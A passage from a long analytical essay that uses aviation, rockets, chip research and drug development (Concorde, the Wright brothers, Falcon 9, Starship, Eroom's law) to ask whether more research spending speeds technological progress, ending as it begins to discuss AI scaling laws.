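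Those governments absorbed the development costs and sold the aircraft for well below what they cost to build, yet both airlines lost money on Concorde in nearly every year of the first five. British Airways later made a profit, not counting the cost of the aircraft, by raising fares and dropping nearly every route except New York. Spending had solved the engineering problem, and more of it would have helped only by making each flight cheaper or quieter. An improved version might have done that, but it never got past the planning stage.

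Ordinary airliners also improved a great deal after the 747, which raised the standard for Concorde and any successor. In the 1990s NASA and American manufacturers worked on another supersonic airliner. Boeing concluded that it would have to be as quiet and economical as the best ordinary aircraft, which it considered impossible, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST*. NASA stopped the programme at the end of the decade.

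### Where progress continued

The International Council on Clean Transportation estimates that new airliners in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1968. Flying also became much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. In the United States, the average fare per mile, adjusted for inflation and not counting baggage fees, fell by roughly half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. Better aircraft were only one reason fares fell, as the government also stopped setting them in 1978.

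Speed alone does not measure these gains. Most passengers valued them more than a faster crossing, and manufacturers could sell them on every route.

### A second attempt

Boom Supersonic's small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025. Within weeks it had flown supersonically without an audible boom on the ground, using an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground but only 295 in the cold air at cruising altitude, so a boom bends upwards as it descends into warmer air. In still air, an aircraft can fly at up to about Mach 1.15, or roughly 1,220 km/h, before its boom reaches the ground. That is fast enough to cut about an hour from a flight across the United States.

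NASA is trying to make supersonic flight quieter. Its X-59 is shaped to keep shock waves from merging into a loud boom, so people below should hear only a thump. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026 (NASA, 2026) and reached its target speed of Mach 1.4 a week later, according to *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone* (Cameron, 2026). NASA plans to fly it over several communities and ask residents what they think of the sound. The X-59 carries only a pilot, and an airliner, being heavier, would tend to make a stronger boom.

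American rules are also changing. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing the 1973 ban with a limit on the boom's pressure at the ground of 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twentieth of the pressure from Concorde's boom (*Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). The agency plans a separate rule for take-off and landing noise and wants both in force by mid-2027. Other countries may take longer, because the United Nations aviation body does not expect to adopt a standard for booms before 2031, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

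Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60–80 passengers at Mach 1.7 for about the price of a business-class ticket. The company has 130 orders and pre-orders, but its engine is unfinished. It is developing its own because the major manufacturers declined to supply one. It first ran the engine's core in November 2026, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), and expects to test a complete engine in mid-2027. The chief executive of United Airlines, one of its customers, has said that Overture will miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Overture may show that a smaller aircraft and better technology have made speed affordable, but this won't be known until airlines have flown it and paid for its fuel and maintenance.

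### Will computing level off too?

Cegłowski thought computing was about to level off, as aviation had. He gave three reasons why airliners had stopped getting faster: each gain in speed cost more than the last, the aircraft harmed people on the ground, and existing ones were already good enough. He saw the same pattern in computers. Processor speeds had stalled around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot, and people were happily replacing desktop computers with less powerful phones. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would be recognisably the same as in 2014.

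Raffel (2026) takes up the aircraft story in his essay *When will language models be good enough?*, though he thinks the talk it comes from has aged imperfectly as a whole. If language models follow the same pattern, developers may keep finding ways to build more capable systems after most customers have stopped paying extra for them. Progress would then shift to price, speed and reliability.

One good reason to doubt that AI will follow the same path is that software costs almost nothing to copy. Concorde's development cost over £100 million per aircraft in service, and each additional aircraft had to be built and fuelled. An AI developer can spread the cost of one model over hundreds of millions of users. Running the model still takes chips and electricity, though, so a more capable model that needs much more computing power for each answer could be too expensive for some markets, as Concorde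 was.

Demand for more capable AI may also behave differently from demand for faster aircraft. A faster aircraft can save a passenger at most the flight time, but a more capable AI model can do work that earlier models could not. Current models may already be good enough for someone who wants an email summarised, but they are not good enough for a company that wants a month-long engineering project done. Whether demand levels off depends on how much the harder work is worth and whether better models can do it.

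No one knows of an AI equivalent of the speed of sound, a point beyond which each gain suddenly costs far more, though one may exist. Chips and power supplies have physical limits, but no one knows what level of AI capability those limits correspond to. Cegłowski's point about harm to bystanders might also apply to AI, since public opposition can restrict a technology that works and has willing buyers.

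Propeller airliners were approaching the limit of how fast they could be made to fly when jets replaced them, and jets later reached a limit of their own. A forecaster who correctly predicts that one method will level off still has to judge whether another will take over.

Parts of Cegłowski's forecast can now be checked. He correctly predicted that nobody would bother to build a 20 GHz chip, and the fastest desktop processors today run at around 6 GHz. But he treated the shift to many processing units working in parallel mainly as a nuisance for programmers, and it turned out to suit neural networks very well.

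He was wrong about AI. He said that serious researchers considered its progress "slow and linear", and offered the simulation of a worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art. Neural networks had already won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012 without simulating any animal's brain. Progress has been roughly linear on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, but hardly slow, since their formula implies that time horizons grew about 45-fold in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

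## When a different method beats a larger budget

Cegłowski judged AI partly by its progress in simulating a worm's nervous system, while researchers using a different method were already making much more progress. Similarly, the scientist Samuel Langley had far more funding than the Wright brothers, who were bicycle makers, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River for the second time in December 1903, nine days before they flew.

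### Langley and the Wright brothers

Samuel Langley, a physicist who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew large unpiloted models in 1896, one of them for nearly 4,700 feet. According to Linda Hall Library, these flights convinced him that he could soon build a piloted aircraft if he had the resources. The War Department promised him $25,000, with another $25,000 to follow after substantial progress. Financial History (2017) reports that he quickly spent the first instalment, and that by late 1900 he employed a chief engineer, Charles Manly, along with seven machinists and three carpenters. In a letter reproduced in *Manned Flight Attempts*, Langley had said he expected construction to cost no more than $50,000.

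Orville and Wilbur Wright paid for their experiments with money from their bicycle business. By their own account, they spent less than $1,000 between 1900 and 1903, including travel to Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. That total excludes the brothers' own time, and Langley's budget likewise excludes his, because he worked without charge. Langley's ten machinists and carpenters cost $800 a month, or $80 each. Paying both brothers that wage for four full years would raise their total to about $8,700, still less than a fifth of Langley's grant.

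Langley put much of his effort into power. His team built an engine of about 50 horsepower, while the Wrights' engine produced about 12. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* calls Langley's engine astonishing for its time. But his aircraft, the Great Aerodrome, was essentially one of his models made four times as large. An exact copy with every dimension four times as large weighs 64 times as much but has only 16 times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up four times the weight. The stress in the frame also rises about fourfold. Peter Jakab, a Smithsonian curator, told Smithsonian Magazine that the model was not a working prototype for any real flying machine.

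Manly, who had no experience as a pilot, took the controls for both launches, on 7 October and 8 December 1903. Langley's team blamed the houseboat's catapult for the failures. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, modified the Aerodrome and got it to make short hops from a lake. The Smithsonian cited those hops as proof that Langley's design could have flown, but withdrew the claim in 1942. Even with a better catapult, Manly would have had no good way to level the wings if a gust tipped them.

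The Wrights treated control as the main problem. They twisted the wings to keep the aircraft level, and learned to fly on gliders. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 miniature wing shapes in a few months. They designed a new glider from those results and made between 700 and 1,000 glides with it in the autumn of 1902 before adding an engine.

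Even if the whole $1,000 had gone on those glides, each would have cost little more than a dollar. Langley's grant worked out at $25,000 for each of his two launches, although it also paid for the engine. The glides were also more useful, because each one tested a full-size wing with a pilot on board, and Langley's model flights had tested neither. More money might have bought Langley a stronger frame and a third launch, but Manly would still have been learning to fly in an aircraft he could barely control.

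### What Falcon 9 cost

SpaceX, founded in 2002, first launched its Falcon 9 rocket in June 2010. NASA staff then used NAFCOM, a cost model that NASA shares with the Air Force, to estimate what the rocket would have cost to develop under different kinds of management.

Such a model is a set of formulas fitted to past projects. An analyst enters the mass of each part, and a formula returns its typical cost. If cost rises with mass to the power 0.6, for example, a tank twice as heavy costs about 1.5 times as much. The analyst then adjusts the result for manufacturing methods, management and testing. According to New Space Economy's *How much would Falcon 9 have cost*, the database behind NAFCOM contained more than 130 NASA and Air Force projects and no commercial ones.

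NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two rounds of results. The government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee under a cost-plus contract, while the company covers any overrun under a fixed-price contract.

| Estimate | Assumed approach | Cost, 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First | Traditional NASA methods, cost-plus | $3,977 million |
| First | More commercial methods, cost-plus | $1,695 million |
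| Revised | Cost-plus | $1,383 million |
| Revised | Fixed-price | $443 million |

SpaceX's own figure was lower than any of these. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk said the company had developed Falcon 9 from a blank sheet to first launch in four and a half years for just over $300 million.

Comparing this figure with the $4 billion in the first row, as people often do, overstates SpaceX's efficiency relative to NASA. It makes SpaceX look thirteen times as efficient, but the analysts revised their estimates after visiting the company. They learned that the rocket reused more existing hardware than they had assumed, and that they had entered some of its structure under electronics. Their new cost-plus estimate was lower than even their first commercial estimate, although it included a second test rocket.

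Part of the remaining gap arises because the two estimates cover different items. The revised cost-plus estimate is $939 million higher than the fixed-price one, but just over half of that difference is the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises, all of which the analysts left out of the fixed-price estimate. Without them, the cost-plus estimate falls to $900 million, about twice the fixed-price one.

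That factor of two comes from the analysts' settings. They assumed stable requirements, lean management, an efficient team and no government oversight for the fixed-price case, and the opposite for the cost-plus case. The model therefore can't show whether a fixed-price contract produces those conditions. NASA (2005) acknowledged in an earlier study of Moon missions that NAFCOM estimates assume requirements will change and budgets will fall short as often as they have in the past, and both problems disrupted the X-30.

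Critics have other reasons to call the comparison uneven. SpaceX started with technology that NASA had already paid for, such as the type of fuel injector used in its Merlin engine, which was developed for Apollo's lunar lander. NASA also gave direct support. Zapata's *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* cites a NASA report that the agency spent a few hundred million dollars on the Falcon 9 part of its cargo programme. And SpaceX designed its rocket to its own requirements, initially for cargo, while a NASA rocket might have had to carry astronauts or suit several other missions.

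Musk's $300 million also leaves out Falcon 1, the small rocket on which SpaceX's engineers gained their experience. But he put the company's total spending up to 2011 at $800 million, which included five Falcon 1 flights, three launch sites, a factory and the Dragon cargo capsule. Even that total is less than the model's $900 million estimate for Falcon 9 alone. So if SpaceX's accounts were right, it did save money, but probably by a factor closer to three than thirteen.

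SpaceX credited a small workforce, few layers of management and making most parts itself. It estimated that every dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5 because of overheads and profit. NASA did not analyse the causes in detail.

### The Space Launch System and Starship

NASA and SpaceX have since developed giant rockets by very different methods. NASA began the Space Launch System (SLS) in 2011 to send astronauts towards the Moon. It uses engines and boosters derived from the Space Shuttle's, and none of it is reusable. SpaceX wants both stages of Starship to fly many times, and it has tested the design by launching rockets, often losing them, and making changes to the next one.

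NASA's SLS rocket first flew in November 2022, about six years late. NASA had spent $23.8 billion on it since 2012, according to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*. Using proven engines and boosters did not keep the cost down, since those contracts alone ran $6 billion over budget. Columbia Gorge News reports that NASA's inspector general expected each of the first four launches to cost at least $4.2 billion with its Orion crew capsule, not counting $42 billion in development costs.

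Upgrades to SLS went worse. In early 2026 NASA stopped work on a more powerful upper stage, an adapter to fit above it and a new launch tower. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) estimates when the contractors would have delivered them:

| Part | Original contract value | Value when work stopped | Original delivery date | Projected delivery date |
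|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage | $962 million | almost $2 billion | March 2021 | November 2028 |
| Adapter | $131 million | $353 million | August 2021 | May 2030 |
| Launch tower | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | December 2026 |

NASA ordered the tower before it had settled the requirements for the upper stage that made a new tower necessary. The contractor underestimated the job, and because the contract was cost-plus, NASA had to cover the extra cost. But fixed prices don't always solve this problem. NASA ordered living quarters for a planned lunar space station at a fixed price but switched to cost-plus in 2024 because it found the fixed-price contract too hard to administer for a development project.

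Starship first flew in April 2023. By August 2025 it had made ten test flights, and SLS had made one. NASA OIG's *2025 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) notes that Starship's seventh, eighth and ninth flights all ended with the loss of the upper stage. SpaceX may have been flying faster than it could learn, or the upper stage may have had several faults, each hiding the next.

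Most of the early Starship flights deliberately stopped just short of orbit. The fourteenth was the first to reach orbit, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 satellites but ended early after an engine shut down (The Vanguard USA, *SpaceX fires Booster 22 as Starship Flight 15 nears*, 2026). Seven weeks later, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught a ship that had circled the Earth 14 times (Boyle, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, 2026). The day before the catch, the ship's booster had run slightly low on fuel, aborted its return to the tower and exploded just above the Gulf of Mexico (IBTimes Australia, *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*).

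SpaceX told the US financial regulator in May 2026 that it had spent more than $15 billion on Starship, including $1.84 billion in 2024 and roughly $3 billion in 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026)). It made five test flights in 2025, so it spent about $600 million per flight, including factories and launch sites. A company with neither a profitable business nor very patient investors could not have paid for that many failures.

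Starship has cost almost two-thirds of what SLS had cost by its first flight. SLS sent an uncrewed Orion around the Moon on that flight, but Starship has not yet carried a crew, refuelled in orbit or landed on the Moon, and it must do all three before NASA can use it as planned. If Starship becomes routinely reusable, later flights could be far cheaper than any SLS flight, but SpaceX has only just begun to recover ships from orbit.

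The clearest difference is that SpaceX's engineers could act on a surprise sooner than NASA's. On the first SLS flight, the Orion capsule's heat shield cracked and lost material in a way nobody had predicted. The investigation delayed every later mission, and more than three years passed without another flight. After losing its ninth ship in May 2025, SpaceX flew the tenth successfully in August. NASA could not have worked that way with SLS, because it had no spare rockets and each one cost billions.

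### Blue Origin and SpaceX

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, started Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Musk started SpaceX. In 2017 he said he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund it. Yet SpaceX reached orbit in September 2008, and Blue Origin did not until January 2025, when its New Glenn rocket made its first flight (Albon (2025), in *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket debuts*).

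SpaceX was probably spending more than Blue Origin when it pulled ahead. It had spent $800 million by 2011, while Bezos had reportedly invested a little over $500 million in Blue Origin by 2014. The usual story of a rich company losing to a poor one is therefore misleading about the early years. The question is why Blue Origin took so long after Bezos increased its funding.

One explanation is that the companies had different goals. Blue Origin first built New Shepard, which carries tourists to the edge of space and back at a small fraction of the speed needed for orbit. That first goal explains why Blue Origin had not launched anything into orbit before 2016, when it announced New Glenn. It doesn't explain why New Glenn, which was planned to fly by 2020, was about five years late.

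The pace of testing may explain more. SpaceX launched Falcon 1 four times in two and a half years, and the first three launches failed. Blue Origin also tested often, but with New Shepard, from which it could learn little about upper stages or returning from orbital speed. Blue Origin's slower approach had an advantage too, since New Glenn reached orbit on its first attempt.

SpaceX also needed customers, while Blue Origin could afford to wait. SpaceX was almost out of money by its fourth launch, and a $1.6 billion NASA contract kept it going a few months later. Needing revenue gives managers a reason to finish something they can sell, but companies that need revenue can also run out of money. Virgin Orbit, which launched small satellites, could not cover its costs and went bankrupt in 2023.

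All three explanations favour SpaceX, and the companies also had different managers, engineers and luck. With only one pair of firms to compare, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. The comparison does show that a patient billionaire's money is not enough to produce an orbital rocket quickly.

Money might have shortened Blue Origin's latest delay. On 28 May 2026 a New Glenn exploded during an engine test (Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral* (2026)). The explosion badly damaged the company's only launchpad for the rocket, and CNA's *Blue Origin delays New Glenn rocket launch into January, sources say* (2026) reports that New Glenn will not fly again before January 2027. When a Falcon 9 blew up in similar circumstances in September 2016, SpaceX resumed launches within five months, from a different pad in California.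 A second New Glenn pad would have been expensive, but Blue Origin would not have had to wait for pad repairs before launching again.

### Cheap, quick and informative tests

A larger budget buys the most progress when tests are cheap and quick and reveal something the engineers need to know. Suppose a rocket engine has 20 hidden faults, and each test reveals one, which the engineers must fix before they can find the next. A full-scale test costs $50 million and takes six months, including the repair. A bench test of small parts costs $1 million and takes two weeks.

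| Faults that bench tests can reveal | Total cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | 10 years |
| 15 of 20 | $265 million | 3.1 years |
| All 20 | $20 million | 9 months |

Doubling the budget for full-scale tests would save little time, because two identical engines tested side by side would probably fail for the same reason. Switching to bench tests would save years, but only for the faults they can reveal. In the middle row, the five faults that need a full-scale test take up four-fifths of the time. AI researchers also look for methods that achieve the same result with fewer resources and call the improvement algorithmic progress.

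Cheap tests can also mislead. Langley's models flew well, which made him confident in a structure that was too weak at full size. The X-30's engineers, by contrast, had no cheap test that could replace a flight at a scramjet's highest speeds.

A large budget sometimes makes testing cheap. SpaceX spent heavily on a factory that could build one Starship after another, so losing a ship no longer stopped the programme. A sponsor who looks only at the low cost of the next test may overlook the billions already spent to make it cheap.

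Frequent failure is also unacceptable in some fields, such as nuclear-powered flight. Even an uncrewed rocket can endanger people. Debris from two of the ships SpaceX lost in early 2025 disrupted air traffic over the Caribbean. The standard is higher still for crewed flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the inspector general praised NASA's fixed-price contracts for lunar landers, but worried that the uncrewed trial landings would not test the landers as astronauts will use them.

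### The cheap efforts that failed

The Wrights and SpaceX are famous because they succeeded, but Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, also tested cheaply and often. He made around 2,000 glides in the 1890s, steering by shifting his weight, and died in 1896 after his glider stalled and fell. The Wrights studied his work and concluded that a pilot needed a better way to control the aircraft.

In 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler for the cargo programme that helped to pay for Falcon 9. Both had the same kind of agreement, but Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, and NASA ended its agreement the following year.

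Looking only at the teams that succeeded can make small teams seem more effective than they are. Suppose 50 small teams each have an independent 4% chance of solving a problem, and one large programme has a 40% chance. There is an 87% chance that at least one small team will succeed, and historians may then write about how a small team beat the government. But a sponsor who could back only one project should have chosen the large programme, which was ten times as likely to succeed as any particular small team.

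If each small team costs a hundredth as much as the large programme, a sponsor could instead fund all 50 for half the price and more than double the chance of success. This is Scherer's case for parallel approaches. It is just as weak if most of the teams share a mistaken idea, as many early aviators did about control.

Even SpaceX came close to failing. Musk has said that after Falcon 1's third failure, the company had money for only one more launch. If the fourth launch had also failed, SpaceX would probably have closed, and people might now cite its method as a mistake.

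## Research that gets harder as it advances

The Wright brothers had to solve the problem of flight only once. Chip makers have doubled transistor density about every two years for half a century, and each doubling has taken more researchers than the last.

### How fast effort has to grow

The research equation gives the growth in effort that such a technology needs to keep up its pace. In percentage form, it reads:

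(1/A) · dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Call the left side g_A, the technology's growth rate, and suppose that effort grows at a constant rate, g_E. Rising effort pushes g_A up at the rate λ·g_E. If β is positive, rising difficulty pulls it down at the rate β·g_A. The two cancel when:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

If a technology grows faster than this rate, its growth slows because difficulty is rising faster than effort, and if it grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. The long-run growth rate does not depend on the constant c, so running laboratories better makes the technology more advanced at every date but does not raise that rate.

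Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 1 and effort grows fourfold every year. The extra effort alone would double the growth rate each year, since 4^0.5 = 2. But the technology also doubles each year, which alone would halve the growth rate. The two effects cancel, so the technology keeps doubling every year as long as effort keeps quadrupling.

Doubling the budget for every future year, on top of this growth, would eventually make the technology 41% more advanced than it would otherwise be (2^0.5 is about 1.41). This is equivalent to a six-month lead, which would not grow further.

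If effort stops growing, the technology stops doubling every year. At that moment it is growing at a rate of ln 2, or 69% a year. With β = 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, so a technology at a level of 100 gains 69 each year from then on.

| Years after effort levels off | Level if effort had kept growing | Level with constant effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 169 |
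| 2 | 400 | 239 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 447 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 793 |

By the tenth year, the technology is improving by about 10% a year. With β above 1, even the yearly additions would shrink. With β between 0 and 1, they would grow, but too slowly to stop the percentage from falling.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so that higher salaries do not count as more research.

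VoxEU's *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find* reports that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It reports a similar pattern in medicine, where steadily lowering death rates from heart disease and breast cancer required more and more research.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes their conclusion but clearly summarizes their figures. Yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. These figures give a rough estimate of β, which equals the growth rate of effort divided by that of the technology if λ is 1 and growth is steady.

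| | Rise in the technology | Rise in research effort | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | about 3,000,000-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | about 1.8-fold | 6- to 24-fold | 3 to 5 |

Chips are the most famous example of research getting harder, but the difficulty grew slowly compared with the improvement. Each doubling of density took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. At the rates in the table, once crop yields had doubled, keeping them growing at the same pace would take 8 to 40 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate a rate of 3.1 for the whole economy, which is much closer to the figure for crops.

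### Fewer drugs for each billion dollars

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported a similar decline in drug development. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall by 2010. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density.

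The tools of drug research improved enormously over the same period. Scannell notes in an essay for the OECD that DNA sequencing improved even more than computer chips did.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. A new drug has to beat older ones that remain on sale as cheap generics, so the standard keeps rising, as it did for supersonic airliners. Regulators became more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, and rarely loosened a requirement once they had tightened it. Companies got used to responding to problems by adding people and money, because returns had been good. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening of chemicals would improve the odds that a drug works in people.

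The overestimate helps explain how laboratory work could become so much more efficient without making new drugs cheaper. About 90% of projects fail when tested in people, although nearly all had presumably worked in animals and cells. Suppose a company screens compounds with a laboratory test and picks the one with the highest score. If test scores and effects in people both follow bell curves, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the chosen compound's expected effect is its score multiplied by the correlation between scores and effects.

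The best of 10,000 compounds scores about 3.9 on average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Screening a hundred times as many compounds therefore raises the expected effect by only 26%. Increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.63 would produce the same gain with the original 10,000. Lubroth writes in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that Scannell's work suggests an improvement of roughly 0.1 in the correlation can offset a hundredfold increase in screening. The money might therefore have been better spent on improving animal models, but a company that pays for a better model may see its rivals copy the resulting discovery.

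The decline stopped around 2010, which Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, also identify as a turning point. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has since "bumped around flat". Costs for large companies have kept rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, though general inflation probably explains part of the increase.

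Counting drugs also gives a minor treatment the same weight as a major one. From at least the 1960s until about 2000, drug companies earned unusually high returns on their research, even as the number of drugs per billion dollars fell sharply. Those returns also depended on prices and market size. Returns have fallen since then and now depend heavily on a few products. Deloitte estimates a return of 7.0% for 2025, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity.

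### Other reasons for falling research productivity

Growth per researcher can fall even if research does not get harder, because researchers may duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, an 18-fold increase in effort raises the rate of progress only 4.2-fold. Duplication would then account for a 4.2-fold fall in research productivity in chips, and rising difficulty for the remaining factor of 4.2. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 and so attribute the whole decline to difficulty.

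Some evidence on λ comes from an unexpected increase in the NIH's budget after the 2008 financial crisis. Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, reports that research funded by the increase did 7–43% worse on various publication measures than research funded by the normal budget. In the research equation, the last dollar of effort is λ times as productive as the average dollar, so this would put λ between 0.57 and 0.93. The NIH may have had to fund weaker proposals, which would lower λ just as duplication does.

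People who enter a growing field may also be less suited to research than those already in it. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, cite work by Ekerdt and Wu in which this lowers average output per researcher, but only temporarily.

Regulation can make a new drug more expensive without making it harder to discover. Scannell considers it one of the main causes of the decline up to 2010, though he adds that most people would not want researchers to treat patients as they did in 1950. Regulation is a poor explanation for chips, because companies can sell a denser chip without a regulator's approval.

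There is also direct evidence that researchers make the easier discoveries first. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulated, inventors were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams. We would expect both changes if newcomers had more to learn before they could add anything. But teams may have grown partly because cheaper communication made it easier to work together.

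The trend in research productivity also depends on how it is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. Measured as transistors added per researcher, productivity in chips rose more than 100,000-fold. In crops, however, productivity fell even by an absolute measure. The absolute yearly gain in yields almost doubled over the period, but research effort grew by a factor of 6 to 24, so the yearly gain per researcher fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

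### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues inferred research productivity from growth instead of counting ideas. This method assumes that ideas translate into output at a fixed rate. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep developing better seeds that farmers do not buy. Yields would stagnate, and the breeders would wrongly appear to have become less productive.

Fort and colleagues tried to measure ideas separately by linking patents to census records for US companies from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per dollar of research had risen. Breakthrough patents per dollar had also risen, tripling according to Asterisk. A breakthrough patent's text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on it.

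Earlier researchers had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues also found a decline in ordinary patents per research dollar when they looked only at publicly listed companies. Such samples may miss much of the change, because manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s.

They also found that when a given company doubled its research spending, its patents rose about 20% in the late 1970s and about 39% in the mid-2010s. These are correlations, and returns diminished steeply in both periods, but research had not become less responsive to money.

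The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a company with 100 patents is granted ten more every year on a constant budget. When it has 200, it still gets the same number of new patents per dollar, but its collection grows by 5% a year instead of 10%, so a measure based on percentage growth has halved. In the research equation with λ = 1, new ideas per unit of effort are proportional to A^(1−β), and percentage growth per unit of effort is proportional to A^(−β). If β is between 0 and 1, new ideas per unit of effort rise as A grows, while percentage growth per unit of effort falls. Rising patents per dollar are compatible with the β of 0.2 for chips, but hard to reconcile with the 3.1 for the economy.

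Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more than patented ones and may have become harder to find. But they found that companies with faster-growing patent collections had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link had not weakened. Growth from other sources had declined, especially after 2002. One explanation they suggest is that companies benefit less than before from each other's ideas.

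Economists who blame markets for the slowdown offer several explanations. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports that research by US manufacturers became much more rewarding between 1976 and 2018, but concludes that the results of that research must also have become obsolete faster as rivalry between companies increased. If one company's new product mainly destroys the value of another's, both may earn a high return on their latest research while the industry gains little.

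Asterisk emphasises how market share is split between more and less productive firms. Suppose half of an industry's workers are at a company that makes 100 units per worker and half are at one that makes 50, so the average is 75. If the more productive company expands to employ 80% of the workers, the average rises to 90 without any new ideas. Decker and colleagues found that US firms' own productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, but that less productive firms had gained market share, for reasons that remain unsettled.

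The market explanations fit the whole economy better than they fit chips. Productivity depends on whether good companies grow and others adopt their methods, but a new chip is just as dense whether or not it sells well. Most likely, many individual technologies do get harder to improve, but this only partly explains why economic growth has disappointed.

Research can also get harder and still be worth paying for. Clancy estimates that the average dollar of US research and development returned nearly $8 in 1998 and about $4.25 in recent years. He attributes all growth in income per person to research and the investment that puts it to use, so the estimate would also fall if markets became less efficient.

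### When effort can no longer grow

For more than four decades, the productivity of chip research fell by about 7% a year while transistor density kept doubling on schedule. Exponential progress can therefore continue while research productivity falls, but only if research effort keeps growing.

The faster research effort had been growing, the sooner progress slows after effort levels off. With constant effort, the research equation makes 1/g_A rise by β every year, so the growth rate halves after 1/(β·g_A) years. If the technology had been growing at its long-run rate, β·g_A equals λ·g_E, and the halving time is 1/(λ·g_E) years. Research effort in chips grew by about 7% a year, so with λ = 1 the growth rate of density would have taken about 15 years to halve. In the earlier example, with effort growing fourfold a year and λ = 0.5, the growth rate halves in 17 months. AI has expanded its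 research effort very quickly, so its progress would slow much sooner than progress in chips.

Across the whole economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, or roughly 3.5% a year. Part of that came from moving a larger share of workers into research, which cannot continue indefinitely. If effort eventually grew only as fast as a population growing by 0.5% a year, the long-run formula, with λ/β at 0.32, would give productivity growth of 0.16% a year, and productivity would take more than 400 years to double. This forecast depends on an estimate of β that Fort and colleagues dispute, and it assumes that machines do not take over research from people.

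Drug development may already have reached this point. The number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, but has probably been flat for the past few years, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). While Eroom's law held, companies had to increase their spending by about 8% a year, after inflation, to keep annual new drug approvals constant. If the law held again and spending stayed level, annual approvals would halve every nine years.

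## What more computing power buys in AI

AI developers have so far kept increasing their research effort, while drug companies seem to have stopped. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the largest models, called training compute, grew about fivefold a year. Each increase improved the standard technical measure of a model's errors surprisingly little, but the increases had a much larger effect on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

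### What a scaling law predicts

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance, 2.30 if it gave it a 10% chance, and zero if it was certain of it. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

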